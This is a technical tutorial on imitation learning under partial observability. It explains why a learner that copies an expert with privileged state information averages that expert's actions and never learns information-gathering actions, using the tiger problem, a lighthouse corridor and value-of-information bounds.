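# Why imitating a better-informed expert yields policies that never gather information

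## Acting on partial information and copying someone who knows more

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by copying an expert's decisions. The expert may be a human, but in robotics and simulation it is often another program, which often has access to facts that the learner will never see. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem this can cause with a traveller who must reach the far shore of a frozen lake that has a patch of weak ice. An expert who knows where the patch is walks across the lake and avoids it. A learner who cannot see the patch ought to take the longer path around the lake. But every demonstration shows someone crossing the ice, so the learner crosses too, and sometimes falls in.

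In general, a learner that copies such an expert perfectly averages the expert's actions over what the learner believes might be true. An expert who already knows the answer has no reason to look, probe or wait for information, so the average leaves those behaviours out even when they would help the learner. It also leaves out *hedging actions*, such as walking around the lake, which are acceptable in every situation but best in none. If the learner also carried a pole for testing the ice, the demonstrations would contain no testing either.

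### Hidden states, beliefs and policies

The *hidden state* is the set of facts that matter for the task but that the learner cannot observe directly, such as the position of the weak ice. An *observation* is the sensor data the learner receives at one step, such as a camera image. The *history* is everything the learner has observed and done so far in an episode, which is one attempt at the task. The *belief* is a probability distribution over hidden states, computed from the history using Bayes' rule.

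A small example comes from Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. You stand in front of two doors. One hides a tiger and the other a large reward, and at the start each arrangement has probability 0.5. You may open a door, or pay a small penalty to listen. Listening points to the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose you listen once and hear the tiger on the left. The belief that it really is on the left becomes

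$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{heard left}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85.$$

A second sound from the left would raise this to about 0.97, while a sound from the right would bring it back to 0.5.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation the agent can distinguish. The expert can distinguish hidden states, so its policy has the form $\pi_E(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The learner can distinguish only histories, so its policy has the form $\pi(a \mid h)$. The learner's policy can do equally well if it takes the belief as input instead of the raw history, because the belief summarises everything in the history that bears on the current state. In practice, few systems compute a belief explicitly. They feed the last few observations, or a running summary of them, to a neural network, which extracts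 what it can.

The standard model for problems of this kind is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It specifies:

- a set of states and a set of actions,
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action,
- a reward for each action in each state,
- a set of observations, and the probability of each one in each state.

If the agent can see the state, a POMDP reduces to an ordinary *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Every POMDP therefore has a fully observed counterpart with the same dynamics and rewards. The informed expert solves this counterpart, while the learner must act in the POMDP. Warrington and colleagues point out that the two "can, and often do, have different optimal policies".

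In the tiger problem, an agent that sees the tiger opens the other door at once. Cassandra and colleagues computed that the best policy for an agent that cannot see it is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. A POMDP treats listening like any other action. Listening carries an immediate penalty and helps only by allowing better choices later. In the fully observed version, it still carries the penalty but has no benefit.

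### Copying as prediction

Most imitation learning treats copying as a prediction problem. The learner sees a history, assigns a probability to each action, and pays a penalty according to how little probability it gave to what the expert did. The usual penalty is the *cross-entropy*:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid h)\Big].$$

The expectation is over training situations, each of which pairs the state the expert saw with the history the learner had. When the expert always takes a single definite action, the sum reduces to one term, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave that action (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). This term is about 0.11 when the learner gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, about 0.69 at 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01.

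This formula does not include reward, so a step onto weak ice and a harmless wrong turn incur the same penalty if the learner gave the expert's choice the same probability in both cases. When the expert acts differently in two situations that look identical to the learner, no policy available to the learner can match both. The penalty is then lowest when the learner averages the expert's action probabilities across those situations. Warrington and colleagues prove this, as do Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*.

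The formula does not specify where the training situations come from. *Behaviour cloning* takes them from the expert's trajectories. A learner that makes a small mistake drifts into situations the expert never visited, where it has had no training and makes more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's trajectories can, in the worst case, make $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

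*On-policy imitation* trains the learner on situations from its own attempts. The standard algorithm is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), by Ross and colleagues. The learner acts, and the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action it would have taken. The learner then retrains on all the data collected so far and acts again. In a kart-racing game, extra laps of expert driving did not improve a learner trained by behaviour cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike and seldom showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track.

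Ross and colleagues also used DAgger to train a Super Mario Bros. player to imitate a planner with full access to the game's internal state, an early example of an informed expert. DAgger still worked well, probably because most of what mattered was on the screen, and the learner received a grid of features around Mario covering the last four images. Imitating an expert that sees more than the learner does no harm when the extra information doesn't change what the expert does, or when the learner can infer it.

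More recent theory has narrowed the difference between the two methods. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss can avoid the quadratic growth for deterministic experts, and that on-policy imitation cannot improve on it without further assumptions. But the paper's main results assume *realizability*, which means that the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose. This assumption fails whenever the expert's action depends on information missing from the learner's history, and a larger network or more data will not restore it.

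Switching to on-policy imitation does not solve the problem either. The expert now labels the situations the learner reaches, but its labels still depend on facts the learner cannot see. Warrington and colleagues trained their frozen-lake learner this way, and it never went around the lake.

### Why anyone trains on an informed expert

Experts with full information are popular despite this problem because they take little compute to query and can label every step. If a simulator holds the map of a building, a shortest-path algorithm can compute the right move from any position. *NavOL* (Wei, Gu and Zhang, 2026) trains a navigation policy this way. The robot sees only its camera and depth images and the goal, while a planner with the full map supplies the best path from wherever the robot has ended up. Wei and colleagues report that querying the planner adds "negligible overhead". On eight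 consumer graphics cards, their system collects more than 2,000 trajectories an hour, averaging over 400 steps each. That is about 800,000 labelled steps an hour, far more than a human demonstrator could provide.

Where no ready-made planner exists, developers often train the expert by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) and let it read the simulator's internal variables. They then train a second policy, with realistic sensors, to copy it. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) calls this *privileged expert distillation* and cites successes in autonomous driving, robotics and language models. The method is attractive because it separates learning to act from learning to interpret images. The expert learns to act from a short list of exact numbers, and the second policy then only has to work out from its images what the expert would do. Song and colleagues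 note that, in controlled comparisons, this converges faster and more stably than reinforcement learning without access to those variables.

Finding an optimal policy for a POMDP is intractable in the worst case, whereas MDPs have many efficient algorithms. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) describes expert distillation as a way around the problem of exploring under partial observability. Avoiding that problem makes the method appealing, but in a task that calls for exploration, it also keeps the learner from discovering that exploring helps. Song and colleagues list the inability to encourage purely information-gathering actions among the method's well-documented failures.

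*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) describes a version of this setup for language models. The teacher's prompt contains a worked solution, the correct answer or an expert demonstration, and the student's prompt contains none of these. The teacher scores text that the student itself produces, so this is on-policy imitation of an informed expert, with the answer as the hidden state.

Agents that imitate better-informed experts can still do well overall. *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent only to imitate shortest paths in simulation, and the agent found objects in real buildings with no further adaptation. The paper also describes the agent as exploring and backtracking, which complicates any flat claim that imitators never gather information. Walking towards a place where the object might be also reveals what is there, so an agent can learn a good deal about a building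 without taking a step just to look. The claim about imitators concerns *informative actions* in a strict sense, those whose only benefit is the observation they produce.

*Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) compares two experts on a task that involves finding as many objects of one kind as possible, such as chairs, within a limited number of steps. One expert was given the location of every target. The other had no information about rooms it had not entered, so it had to search. The fully informed expert scored higher than the searching expert, but the model trained to imitate it did worse. With 2,000 steps, that model found 65.5% of the reachable targets, against 72.7% for the model trained on the searching expert. The same model without either kind of training found 44.8%, so imitating the informed expert still helped considerably. The comparison covers ten unseen scenes,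 and the two experts also planned in different units (objects for one, rooms for the other), so information may not account for the whole difference.

### Two meanings of "imitation gap"

The literature uses "imitation gap" in two senses. Weihs and colleagues mean the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy that a student restricted to its own observations learns by imitating the teacher. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses the term similarly, for cases where the expert's policy is wrong for the learner because the two can observe different things. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) instead defines the gap as the expert's expected reward minus the learner's, $J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)$, and *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) defines it in much the same way.

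Missing information can make a learner's policy differ from the expert's without reducing its reward. For example, an expert might pass a pillar on the left or the right depending on something the learner cannot see, when both ways are equally good. A learner that sees everything the expert sees may still earn much less reward if it has had too few demonstrations, even though it could match the expert with more data.

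Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, keep the two apart. In their grid example the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells and heads for the goal without turning. The student sees only the three cells in front of it and must turn to find its way. The policy gap vanishes if, once the student's observation is known, the teacher's extra information makes no further difference to its action. Mammadov and colleagues also quote a bound that links the two gaps. If the average mismatch between the policies is at most $\varepsilon$, the expert's advantage in total reward is at most

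$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step in absolute size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. This is weak comfort. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the mismatch must fall below about 0.00005 before the bound excludes even the worst conceivable outcome.

Another drawback of the reward meaning is that, when the expert knows more than the learner, it counts lost reward that no training could recover. On the frozen lake, even the learner's best possible policy earns less than the expert's, because the way around is longer. A fairer comparison is with the best policy that uses only the learner's own observations. Here, "imitation gap" therefore has the first meaning, the difference between the informed expert's policy and the policy the imitator can learn from it.

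## What the imitator learns: the expert's actions averaged over what might be true

The size of the imitation gap depends on which policy the imitator learns. For the cross-entropy penalty, a short calculation gives that policy exactly.

### Deriving the averaged policy

Let $\mu(s,h)$ be the probability that a training situation pairs the state $s$, which the expert sees, with the history $h$, which the learner sees. Written out as a sum, the expected cross-entropy is

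$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{h}\sum_{s}\mu(s,h)\sum_a \pi_E(a\mid s)\,\log\pi(a\mid h).$$

Now split $\mu(s,h)$ into $\mu(h)$, how often the history occurs, and $\mu(s\mid h)$, how often each state accompanies it. The learner's term, $\log\pi(a\mid h)$, is the same for every state that shares the history, so the sum over states acts only on the expert's probabilities:

$$L(\pi) = \sum_h \mu(h)\Big[-\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid h)\,\log \pi(a\mid h)\Big], \qquad \bar\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\,\pi_E(a\mid s).$$

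The loss now depends on the expert only through the averaged policy $\bar\pi$. Since the learner can choose its probabilities separately for each history, it can minimise each bracket separately. By Gibbs' inequality, $-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$ is smallest when $q=p$, so the loss is lowest when $\pi(a\mid h)=\bar\pi(a\mid h)$ for every history that occurs in training. If hidden states are as frequent in training as in the world, the weights $\mu(s\mid h)$ are the learner's belief.

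Suppose a history leaves three hidden states possible, with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and the expert takes a different definite action in each. The imitator takes the three actions with those same probabilities, and its average penalty is about 0.90. A learner that put 0.98 on the likeliest action and 0.01 on each of the others would average about 1.85, because the logarithmic penalty for confident mistakes is large.

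Weihs and colleagues illustrate the same result with a triangle whose corners are three of the expert's policies. The imitator's policy is a point inside the triangle, and its position depends on the belief. The imitator therefore never gives an action more than the highest probability the expert gives it in any possible state. An action the expert takes in no state, such as looking, gets no probability at all.

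Weihs and colleagues state the result as their Proposition 1. They write $f(s)$ for what the student can observe in state $s$, and show that the student's policy after imitation is

$$\pi^{\text{IL}}_f(o)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\pi^{\text{teach}}(S)\mid f(S)=o\big].$$

The proposition assumes that the student can choose any policy that depends on the state only through $f$, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

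Theorem 1 of Warrington and colleagues has the same content. They call the average the *implicit policy* of the expert:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid b)=\mathbb{E}_{d^{\eta}(s\mid b)}\big[\pi_E(a\mid s)\big].$$

Here $b$ is the learner's summary of its history, $\eta$ is whatever policy generated the training situations, and $d^{\eta}(s\mid b)$ is how often state $s$ accompanied $b$ under that policy. Their assumption is slightly weaker, since it only requires the learner's options to include the implicit policies. Their proof also shows that the result covers only the values of $b$ that $\eta$ reaches, because the training loss does not constrain the learner elsewhere.

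Real networks can't represent every policy, and training stops short of the exact minimum, but these limits matter less than they might seem. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove in *PAST* that for any restricted set of policies, the one that best imitates the informed teacher is also the one that best approximates the average, so a network that is too small still learns a poor approximation of that same average.

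The learner can reach this average without anyone computing it. Warrington and colleagues point out that drawing several hidden states for one history would take a model of the environment, but training works with the single state in each example. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, show that the gradient of the loss with respect to the learner's raw score for each action equals the learner's current probability minus the averaged one. When the two are equal, the gradient is zero because the effects of labels from different hidden states cancel.

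### The loss that training cannot remove

When the expert's labels conflict, even the averaged policy leaves some loss behind. To see how much, it helps to use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is the extra penalty for predicting $q$ when the truth is $p$. It differs from the cross-entropy only by the randomness in the expert's own choices, which the learner cannot affect. Inserting $\bar\pi$ into the logarithm splits the divergence in two:

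$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi_E\,\|\,\bar\pi)\big]}_{I(A;S\mid H)}+\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

The second term measures how far the learner is from the average, and training can bring it to zero. The first term doesn't contain the learner's policy. It equals the *conditional mutual information* between the expert's action $A$ and the state $S$ given the history $H$, which is how much revealing the state would reduce uncertainty about the expert's action for someone who already knows the history.

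Several recent papers on language models prove this identity. They study *self-distillation*, in which one model plays both the student and a teacher that has the answer in its prompt. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) call the identity "Mixture Optimum and Irreducible Loss" in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. They add that the averaged distribution is at least as random as the teacher's distributions are on average, so imitation can leave the student less certain than its teacher.

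If the expert always takes one definite action, the irreducible loss is the entropy of the averaged policy. In the two-door tiger problem, this loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ before the learner hears anything, about 0.42 after one sound, and about 0.14 after two sounds from the same side. Better observations lower it, while more data and a larger network only help the learner estimate and fit the average more accurately.

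Warrington and colleagues measured such a floor. In their two gridworlds, the divergence between expert and learner levelled off at a high value under ordinary imitation and became small only when they also altered the expert. A plateau in the loss is not enough to identify its cause, however, because a weak network can produce one too. Hossain and colleagues note that the mutual information cannot be evaluated during training.

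The floor on the student's loss also poorly predicts how much reward it loses. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a hidden style setting decides which of two equally good phrasings the teacher uses. The student can't predict the phrasing, so its loss never reaches zero, but it loses no reward by guessing.

In an example from Feng and colleagues, by contrast, perfect imitation doesn't improve the student at all. The task is to write a string of $T$ binary digits, and a checker accepts it only if all the digits are the same. The student initially chooses each digit by a fair coin flip, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or once in 512 attempts for ten digits. The teacher can read the student's finished attempt and always succeeds by writing its last digit in every position. But the student learns from the teacher's advice on the beginnings of its own attempts, which give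 no information about the last digit. Averaged over both possibilities, the advice is to write 0 or 1 with equal probability, which the student already does. All of the divergence between the student and the teacher is irreducible.

### What other loss functions produce

The average above is a mixture, in which the imitator picks one of the expert's actions at random, but other losses can give other kinds of average. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, developers often minimise the squared distance between the learner's action and the expert's. The best single answer is then the mean of the expert's actions. Suppose the expert steers 20 degrees left around an obstacle when the road beyond is clear on the left, and 20 degrees right when it is clear on the right. A learner that cannot see beyond the obstacle steers straight ahead and hits it. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper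 on autonomous driving, observes that the mean need not match any action in the demonstrations, though a finite network may settle on one of the two directions instead.

Averaging the expert's actions can also work by luck. If the expert drives at 20 km/h when a pedestrian is about to step out and at 50 km/h otherwise, a learner that assigns both cases equal probability will drive at 35 km/h, which might be a reasonable compromise. The loss does not distinguish this case from the one where averaging causes a collision.

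Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, trace the collision to the combination of a policy with only one peak and the usual, *forward* direction of KL divergence. Their example is a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. The learner's policy is a bell curve over steering angles with a fixed width, and fitting it by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising squared error. Forward KL becomes infinite if the learner gives zero probability to something the expert does, so the fitted curve covers both sides and puts most of its probability in between. Their driver has no preference and no hidden information, but the data look the same to a learner that can't see the reason for a choice. A policy with two peaks would avoid the collision, but it would only reproduce the expert's mixture of actions by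 going left or right at random.

Ke and colleagues recommend the *reverse* KL divergence, $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)$, which penalises the learner for actions the expert rarely takes but not for leaving out some of the expert's actions. Their single-peaked learner then settles on one side. In their experiments, policies trained with reverse KL collapsed to one of the demonstrated behaviours, while those trained with forward KL steered between them. Counting disagreements has a similar effect when the expert's actions are deterministic, because the learner does best by always taking the action with the highest averaged probability.

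Reverse KL behaves differently when the learner can choose any policy over a list of actions and compares itself with the expert's distribution in each hidden state separately. Feng and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both show that the best policy is then proportional to a geometric mean:

$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_E(a\mid s)\,\big|\,h\big]\Big).$$

The geometric mean multiplies probabilities, so an action needs support in every possible state to keep much weight. For example, there might be two equally likely states and three actions. In one state the teacher gives "left" a probability of 0.89, "right" 0.01 and "wait" 0.10, and in the other it swaps the probabilities of "left" and "right". The ordinary average gives "wait" a probability of 0.10, while the normalized geometric mean gives it about 0.35. *DemoPSD* (2026) uses a geometric mixture of teacher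 and student in self-distillation partly because this suppresses words to which only the informed teacher gives high probability.

Minimizing reverse KL can recover hedging actions only if the expert already gives them some probability. Language models give every word at least some probability. But an expert that takes a single action in each state gives all other actions zero probability, and if its action varies with the state, every policy available to the learner has infinite reverse KL.

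### The one-dimensional lighthouse

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the averaging result with a corridor whose cells are numbered from $-N$ to $N$. The agent starts at 0, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. At each step, the agent moves one cell left or right. It can see $i$ cells in each direction and remembers everything it has seen and done. They also trained learners on a two-dimensional version.

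An expert that knows where the goal is walks straight to it in $N$ steps. Without that knowledge, the best policy is to pick a direction and walk until the agent can see the end, which takes $N-i$ steps. If the goal is there, the agent walks $i$ more steps to reach it. Otherwise it turns round and walks $2N-i$ steps to the other end. These two distances average $N$, so the expected length of the whole trip is $(N-i)+N=2N-i$ steps.

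The imitator's behaviour follows from the formula for $\bar\pi$. Until an end comes into view, both positions of the goal remain equally likely. The expert goes left in one case and right in the other, so the imitator goes left or right with probability 0.5 at every step. Let $M=N-i$, and let $T(x)$ be the expected number of steps from cell $x$ until an end comes into view. Then

$$T(x)=1+\tfrac12 T(x-1)+\tfrac12 T(x+1),\qquad T(M)=T(-M)=0,$$

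and the solution is $T(x)=M^2-x^2$. From the start this is $(N-i)^2$ steps. Once the imitator sees an end, it knows where the goal is, copies the expert correctly, and needs $N$ more steps on average.

With $N=10$ and $i=1$, the imitator wanders for 81 steps and reaches the goal after 91, while the best policy takes 19. Here is the same comparison for other vision radii, still with $N=10$.

| Vision radius $i$ | Imitator's average steps | Best policy's average steps |
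|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 19 |
| 3 | 59 | 17 |
| 5 | 35 | 15 |
| 7 | 19 | 13 |
| 9 | 11 | 11 |

The imitator's time grows with the square of the distance it must cover without seeing an end, while the best policy's time grows only linearly. In a corridor with $N=100$ and $i=1$, the imitator's time is 9,901 and the best policy's is 199. At $i=9$, the first step in either direction brings an end into view, so the imitator loses no time by guessing.

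The expert takes both actions, left and right, and walking either way eventually gives the learner the information it needs, but the imitator keeps switching direction. A learner that broke every tie by going right would match the best policy exactly, so a loss that favours one mode could solve this particular task. But such a loss could also fail completely, because a learner that settled on right in one cell and left in the next would step back and forth between them forever.

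### What the average depends on

The figure of 81 steps depends on the training histories not revealing the goal before an end comes into view. Weihs and colleagues ensure this by training uniformly over all combinations of goal and path, so each path appears equally often with the goal on the left and on the right. The expert's own trajectories would violate this condition because the expert's first step already points to the goal. A learner trained on them would come to treat its own first step as evidence of where the goal is.

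The imitator's policy also depends on the proportion of training goals on each side, because the weights in the average are frequencies in the training data, even if those differ from the frequencies in the world. Suppose 80% of the training situations have the goal on the right. The imitator then goes right with probability 0.8, and with $N=10$ and $i=1$ it sees an end after about 15 steps. It needs about 25 steps in total when tested on goals that are equally likely to be on either side, compared with 91 for a learner trained on balanced data. The less accurate belief gives a better policy here because it happens to make the learner move more consistently in one direction.

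On-policy imitation removes the evidence that the expert's actions give about the hidden state, because the learner now chooses the actions in its own histories without knowing that state. For a learner that remembers everything, the joint probability of a hidden state and a history is the probability of the starting state, transitions and observations, multiplied by the learner's own action probabilities, $\pi(a\mid h)$ at each step. These action probabilities are the same for every hidden state, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. The weights in the average are therefore the ordinary belief, whatever policy the learner follows, and its policy affects only which histories appear in training.

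Memory also helps because a long enough history may reveal what the expert sees. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) shows that if the history contains all of the expert's extra information, the shortfall in reward has a bound proportional to $T^2\epsilon$, as in imitation without hidden information.

A learner that sees only its current view takes longer in the lighthouse. When it meets an empty end it steps away, as the expert would, but one step later it sees blank corridor and has forgotten the end. It goes back to moving at random and may return to the same empty end many times. The expected number of steps becomes $3(N-i)^2+i$, which is 244 for $N=10$ and $i=1$. The training labels are as good as before, but the learner averages them over more possibilities because it can't distinguish situations that a learner with memory could.

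Without full memory, the learner's own behaviour also starts to affect the average. A small case shows how. Take a corridor of seven cells ($N=3$, $i=1$) and a learner that knows its position but remembers nothing else. One step to the right of the start, it may be on its way to a goal on the right, or on its way back from an empty right end. The mix depends on how it moves:

- At first, the learner moves at random unless it can see an end. It visits this cell twice per episode on average when the goal is on the right, and four times when the goal is on the left. A third of the expert's labels there point right.
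- After retraining on those labels, and on their mirror image on the other side of the start, the learner goes right from this cell with probability 1/3. The average visits change to 3 and 4.5, so the share of labels pointing right rises to 0.4.
- Retraining on each new set of attempts gives 0.375, then about 0.385, and the probability eventually settles near 0.382.

At that value, averaging the expert's actions over the situations the learner's policy produces gives back the same policy, so the policy is a *fixed point*. The learner now takes longer to reach the goal than when it moved at random, about 14.7 steps compared with 13.

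Warrington and colleagues use this general form of on-policy imitation, since their learners condition on the last few observations and actions. They prove that repeated rounds of acting and retraining converge to the implicit policy if the learner can represent it and each round finds the exact minimum. They report that the procedure also converges in practice when neither condition fully holds.

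## Why an informed expert never demonstrates looking

A fully trained imitator takes an action only if the expert takes it in at least one hidden state that the imitator considers possible. So the imitator will look before acting only if an expert who can already see the state has some reason to look. The expert has such a reason only if the observation is worth something to it, and decision theory provides a way to measure that worth.

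### The value of information

Suppose an agent with belief $b$ must choose one action, and action $a$ pays $R(s,a)$ in state $s$. Without further information, the most it can expect is

$$V(b)=\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

Now suppose the agent first receives an observation $o$, which occurs with probability $P(o\mid b)$ and changes the belief to $b^o$. The agent can choose a different action after each observation. The *value of information* is how much this raises its expected reward:

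$$\mathrm{VOI}(b)=\sum_o P(o\mid b)\,V(b^o)\;-\;V(b).$$

The formula leaves out the cost of the observation, which has to be subtracted separately. Krause and Guestrin (2009), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, trace the idea to Howard's 1966 work on decision analysis and Lindley's 1956 work on the design of experiments. They give the example of medical tests, which sometimes cost more than any of their results could be worth.

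The value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it observed. Let $a^*$ be the best action at $b$. After any observation, the best action is at least as good as $a^*$, so

$$\sum_o P(o\mid b)\,V(b^o)\;\ge\;\sum_o P(o\mid b)\sum_s b^o(s)\,R(s,a^*)\;=\;\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a^*)\;=\;V(b).$$

The first equality holds because the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average back to the old one. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) proves its Theorem 1 this way. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) gets the same result from the fact that $V$ is a convex function of the belief. The proof also covers problems with many steps if $a$ stands for a complete plan (a rule for all later choices), because the expected reward of a fixed plan is still a weighted average over states.

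The value of information is zero whenever one action is best after every possible observation. For example, a doctor who would prescribe the same drug whatever a test showed gains nothing from the test. In the extreme case of certainty, $b$ gives one state probability 1, and Bayes' rule leaves it at 1 after any observation that can occur. Then $b^o=b$, so the value of information is $V(b)-V(b)=0$.

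### Why looking drops out of the average

An informed expert is certain at every step, because it sees the current state each time it acts. Suppose looking costs $c$, takes one step and leaves the state unchanged. Let $V_E(s)$ be the most the expert can earn from state $s$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. An expert that looks first is in the same state one step later, so it can earn at most

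$$-c+\gamma V_E(s).$$

If $c$ is positive and $V_E(s)$ is not negative, this is less than $V_E(s)$, and an optimal expert doesn't look. If that is true in every state, the averaged policy gives looking the probability

$$\bar\pi(\text{look}\mid h)=\sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\,\pi_E(\text{look}\mid s)=\sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\cdot 0=0.$$

We can call this the *support argument*, since the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. Every term in the sum is zero whatever the weights $\mu(s\mid h)$ are, so the imitator is no more likely to look when it is completely unsure than when it is certain. More data, a better memory or on-policy training can change the weights, but the sum stays at zero. The accuracy of looking and its usefulness to the imitator don't matter either, because neither affects what the expert does.

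Imitation also teaches a learner that already looks to stop looking. If the learner looks with probability $p$, its cross-entropy penalty is at least $-\log(1-p)$ higher than it needs to be. Training therefore keeps pushing $p$ towards zero, although $p$ never reaches zero in a network that gives every action some probability.

This can happen even when the expert doesn't know everything. Vuorio and colleagues describe a robot that learns to pick fruit from human demonstrations. People judge ripeness partly by touch, but the robot has only a camera. When it can't tell whether a fruit is ripe, it should turn the fruit around and inspect it from all sides. The human pickers gather this information by touching the fruit, so they never demonstrate the visual inspection that the robot needs.

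*Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) defines a type of problem where looking is completely separate from acting. The world produces no observations, but at any step the agent can learn the exact state from an oracle, such as a human or a very accurate sensor, for a fixed reward penalty. An informed expert already knows the state, so it would never consult the oracle. Its imitator would never do so either, and would act throughout the episode on only its starting belief and its knowledge of its own actions.

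### What not looking costs

Arora and colleagues use the value of information to bound the loss. They define an informative action by two conditions. The optimal fully informed policy never takes it, in any state or at any time, and its only effect besides its cost is to deliver an observation. Their Theorem 2 concerns methods that choose only among the actions of fully informed policies. If an informative action costs $c$ and its value of information is at least $c$, such a method falls short of the optimum by at least

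$$\mathrm{VOI}(b)-c.$$

On average, an agent that looks and acts on the result earns $V(b)+\mathrm{VOI}(b)-c$, while an agent that never looks earns at most $V(b)$.

This requires $V(b)$ to be the best value available *without* looking. Arora and colleagues write it as the optimal value of the belief, but if the optimal policy is to look, that value already includes the benefit of looking, so the bound shrinks to zero. They also apply the theorem to planners such as QMDP, although a planner that averages values instead of actions can score listening quite differently.

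The main example is a version of the tiger problem in which the tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 100, and opening the tiger's door gives 0. Listening reduces the reward by 1 and always reveals which door the tiger is behind.

- The expert opens the safe door at once and earns 100.
- The imitator opens a door at random and earns $0.5\times100+0.5\times0=50$.
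- An agent that listens first earns $100-1=99$.

The value of information is $100-50=50$, and the imitator loses $50-1=49$.

If listening reduces the reward by $c$ instead of 1, the imitator still gets 50, because it never listens. Its loss is $50-c$ for any $c$ up to 50, so it loses most when the penalty for listening is close to zero. It loses 25 when $c=25$ and 49.99 when $c=0.01$.

If the penalty for listening is exactly zero and there is no discounting, the expert earns 100 whether or not it listens first, so both choices are optimal and the argument no longer determines which one it makes. If the expert listens with probability $q$, the imitator does the same and earns $50+50q$. Two equally good experts could therefore produce one imitator that earns 50 and another that earns nearly 100. A discount factor below 1 makes not listening strictly better for the expert, because listening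 delays the prize by a step.

To use the theorem, one needs to find an informative action and estimate its value. Arora and colleagues point out that finding one doesn't require solving the POMDP. Calculating the exact loss may be much harder. Krause and Guestrin prove that computing the value of information is #P-complete even in one very simple class of models, so an efficient exact method almost certainly doesn't exist.

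### When listening can be wrong

For the classic tiger problem, where listening is right 85% of the time, Kaelbling et al. (1998) set the prize at 10, the penalty for opening the tiger's door at 100 and the cost of listening at 1. If the agent believes with probability $p$ that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door pays on average

$$10p-100(1-p)=110p-100.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above about 0.91. One sound brings the belief only to 0.85, so the agent needs two agreeing sounds before opening a door is worthwhile.

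The table shows what an agent can expect from opening a door, depending on how many more times it has heard the tiger on the left than on the right. The last column is for a hypothetical imitator that received these sounds without a penalty for listening. It opens the right-hand door with probability $p$ and the left-hand door otherwise.

| Lead in sounds | Belief | Best door | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
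| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | −18.1 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 8.8 |

In the actual problem, the imitator never listens, so it stays in the first row and earns −45 per door. An agent that listens until it has heard two more sounds from one door than from the other needs about 2.7 sounds on average and then picks the safe door 97% of the time. It earns about 4.0 per door after subtracting the penalty for listening. The imitator therefore earns about 49 less per door, and this gap is almost the same as in the exact version only by coincidence.

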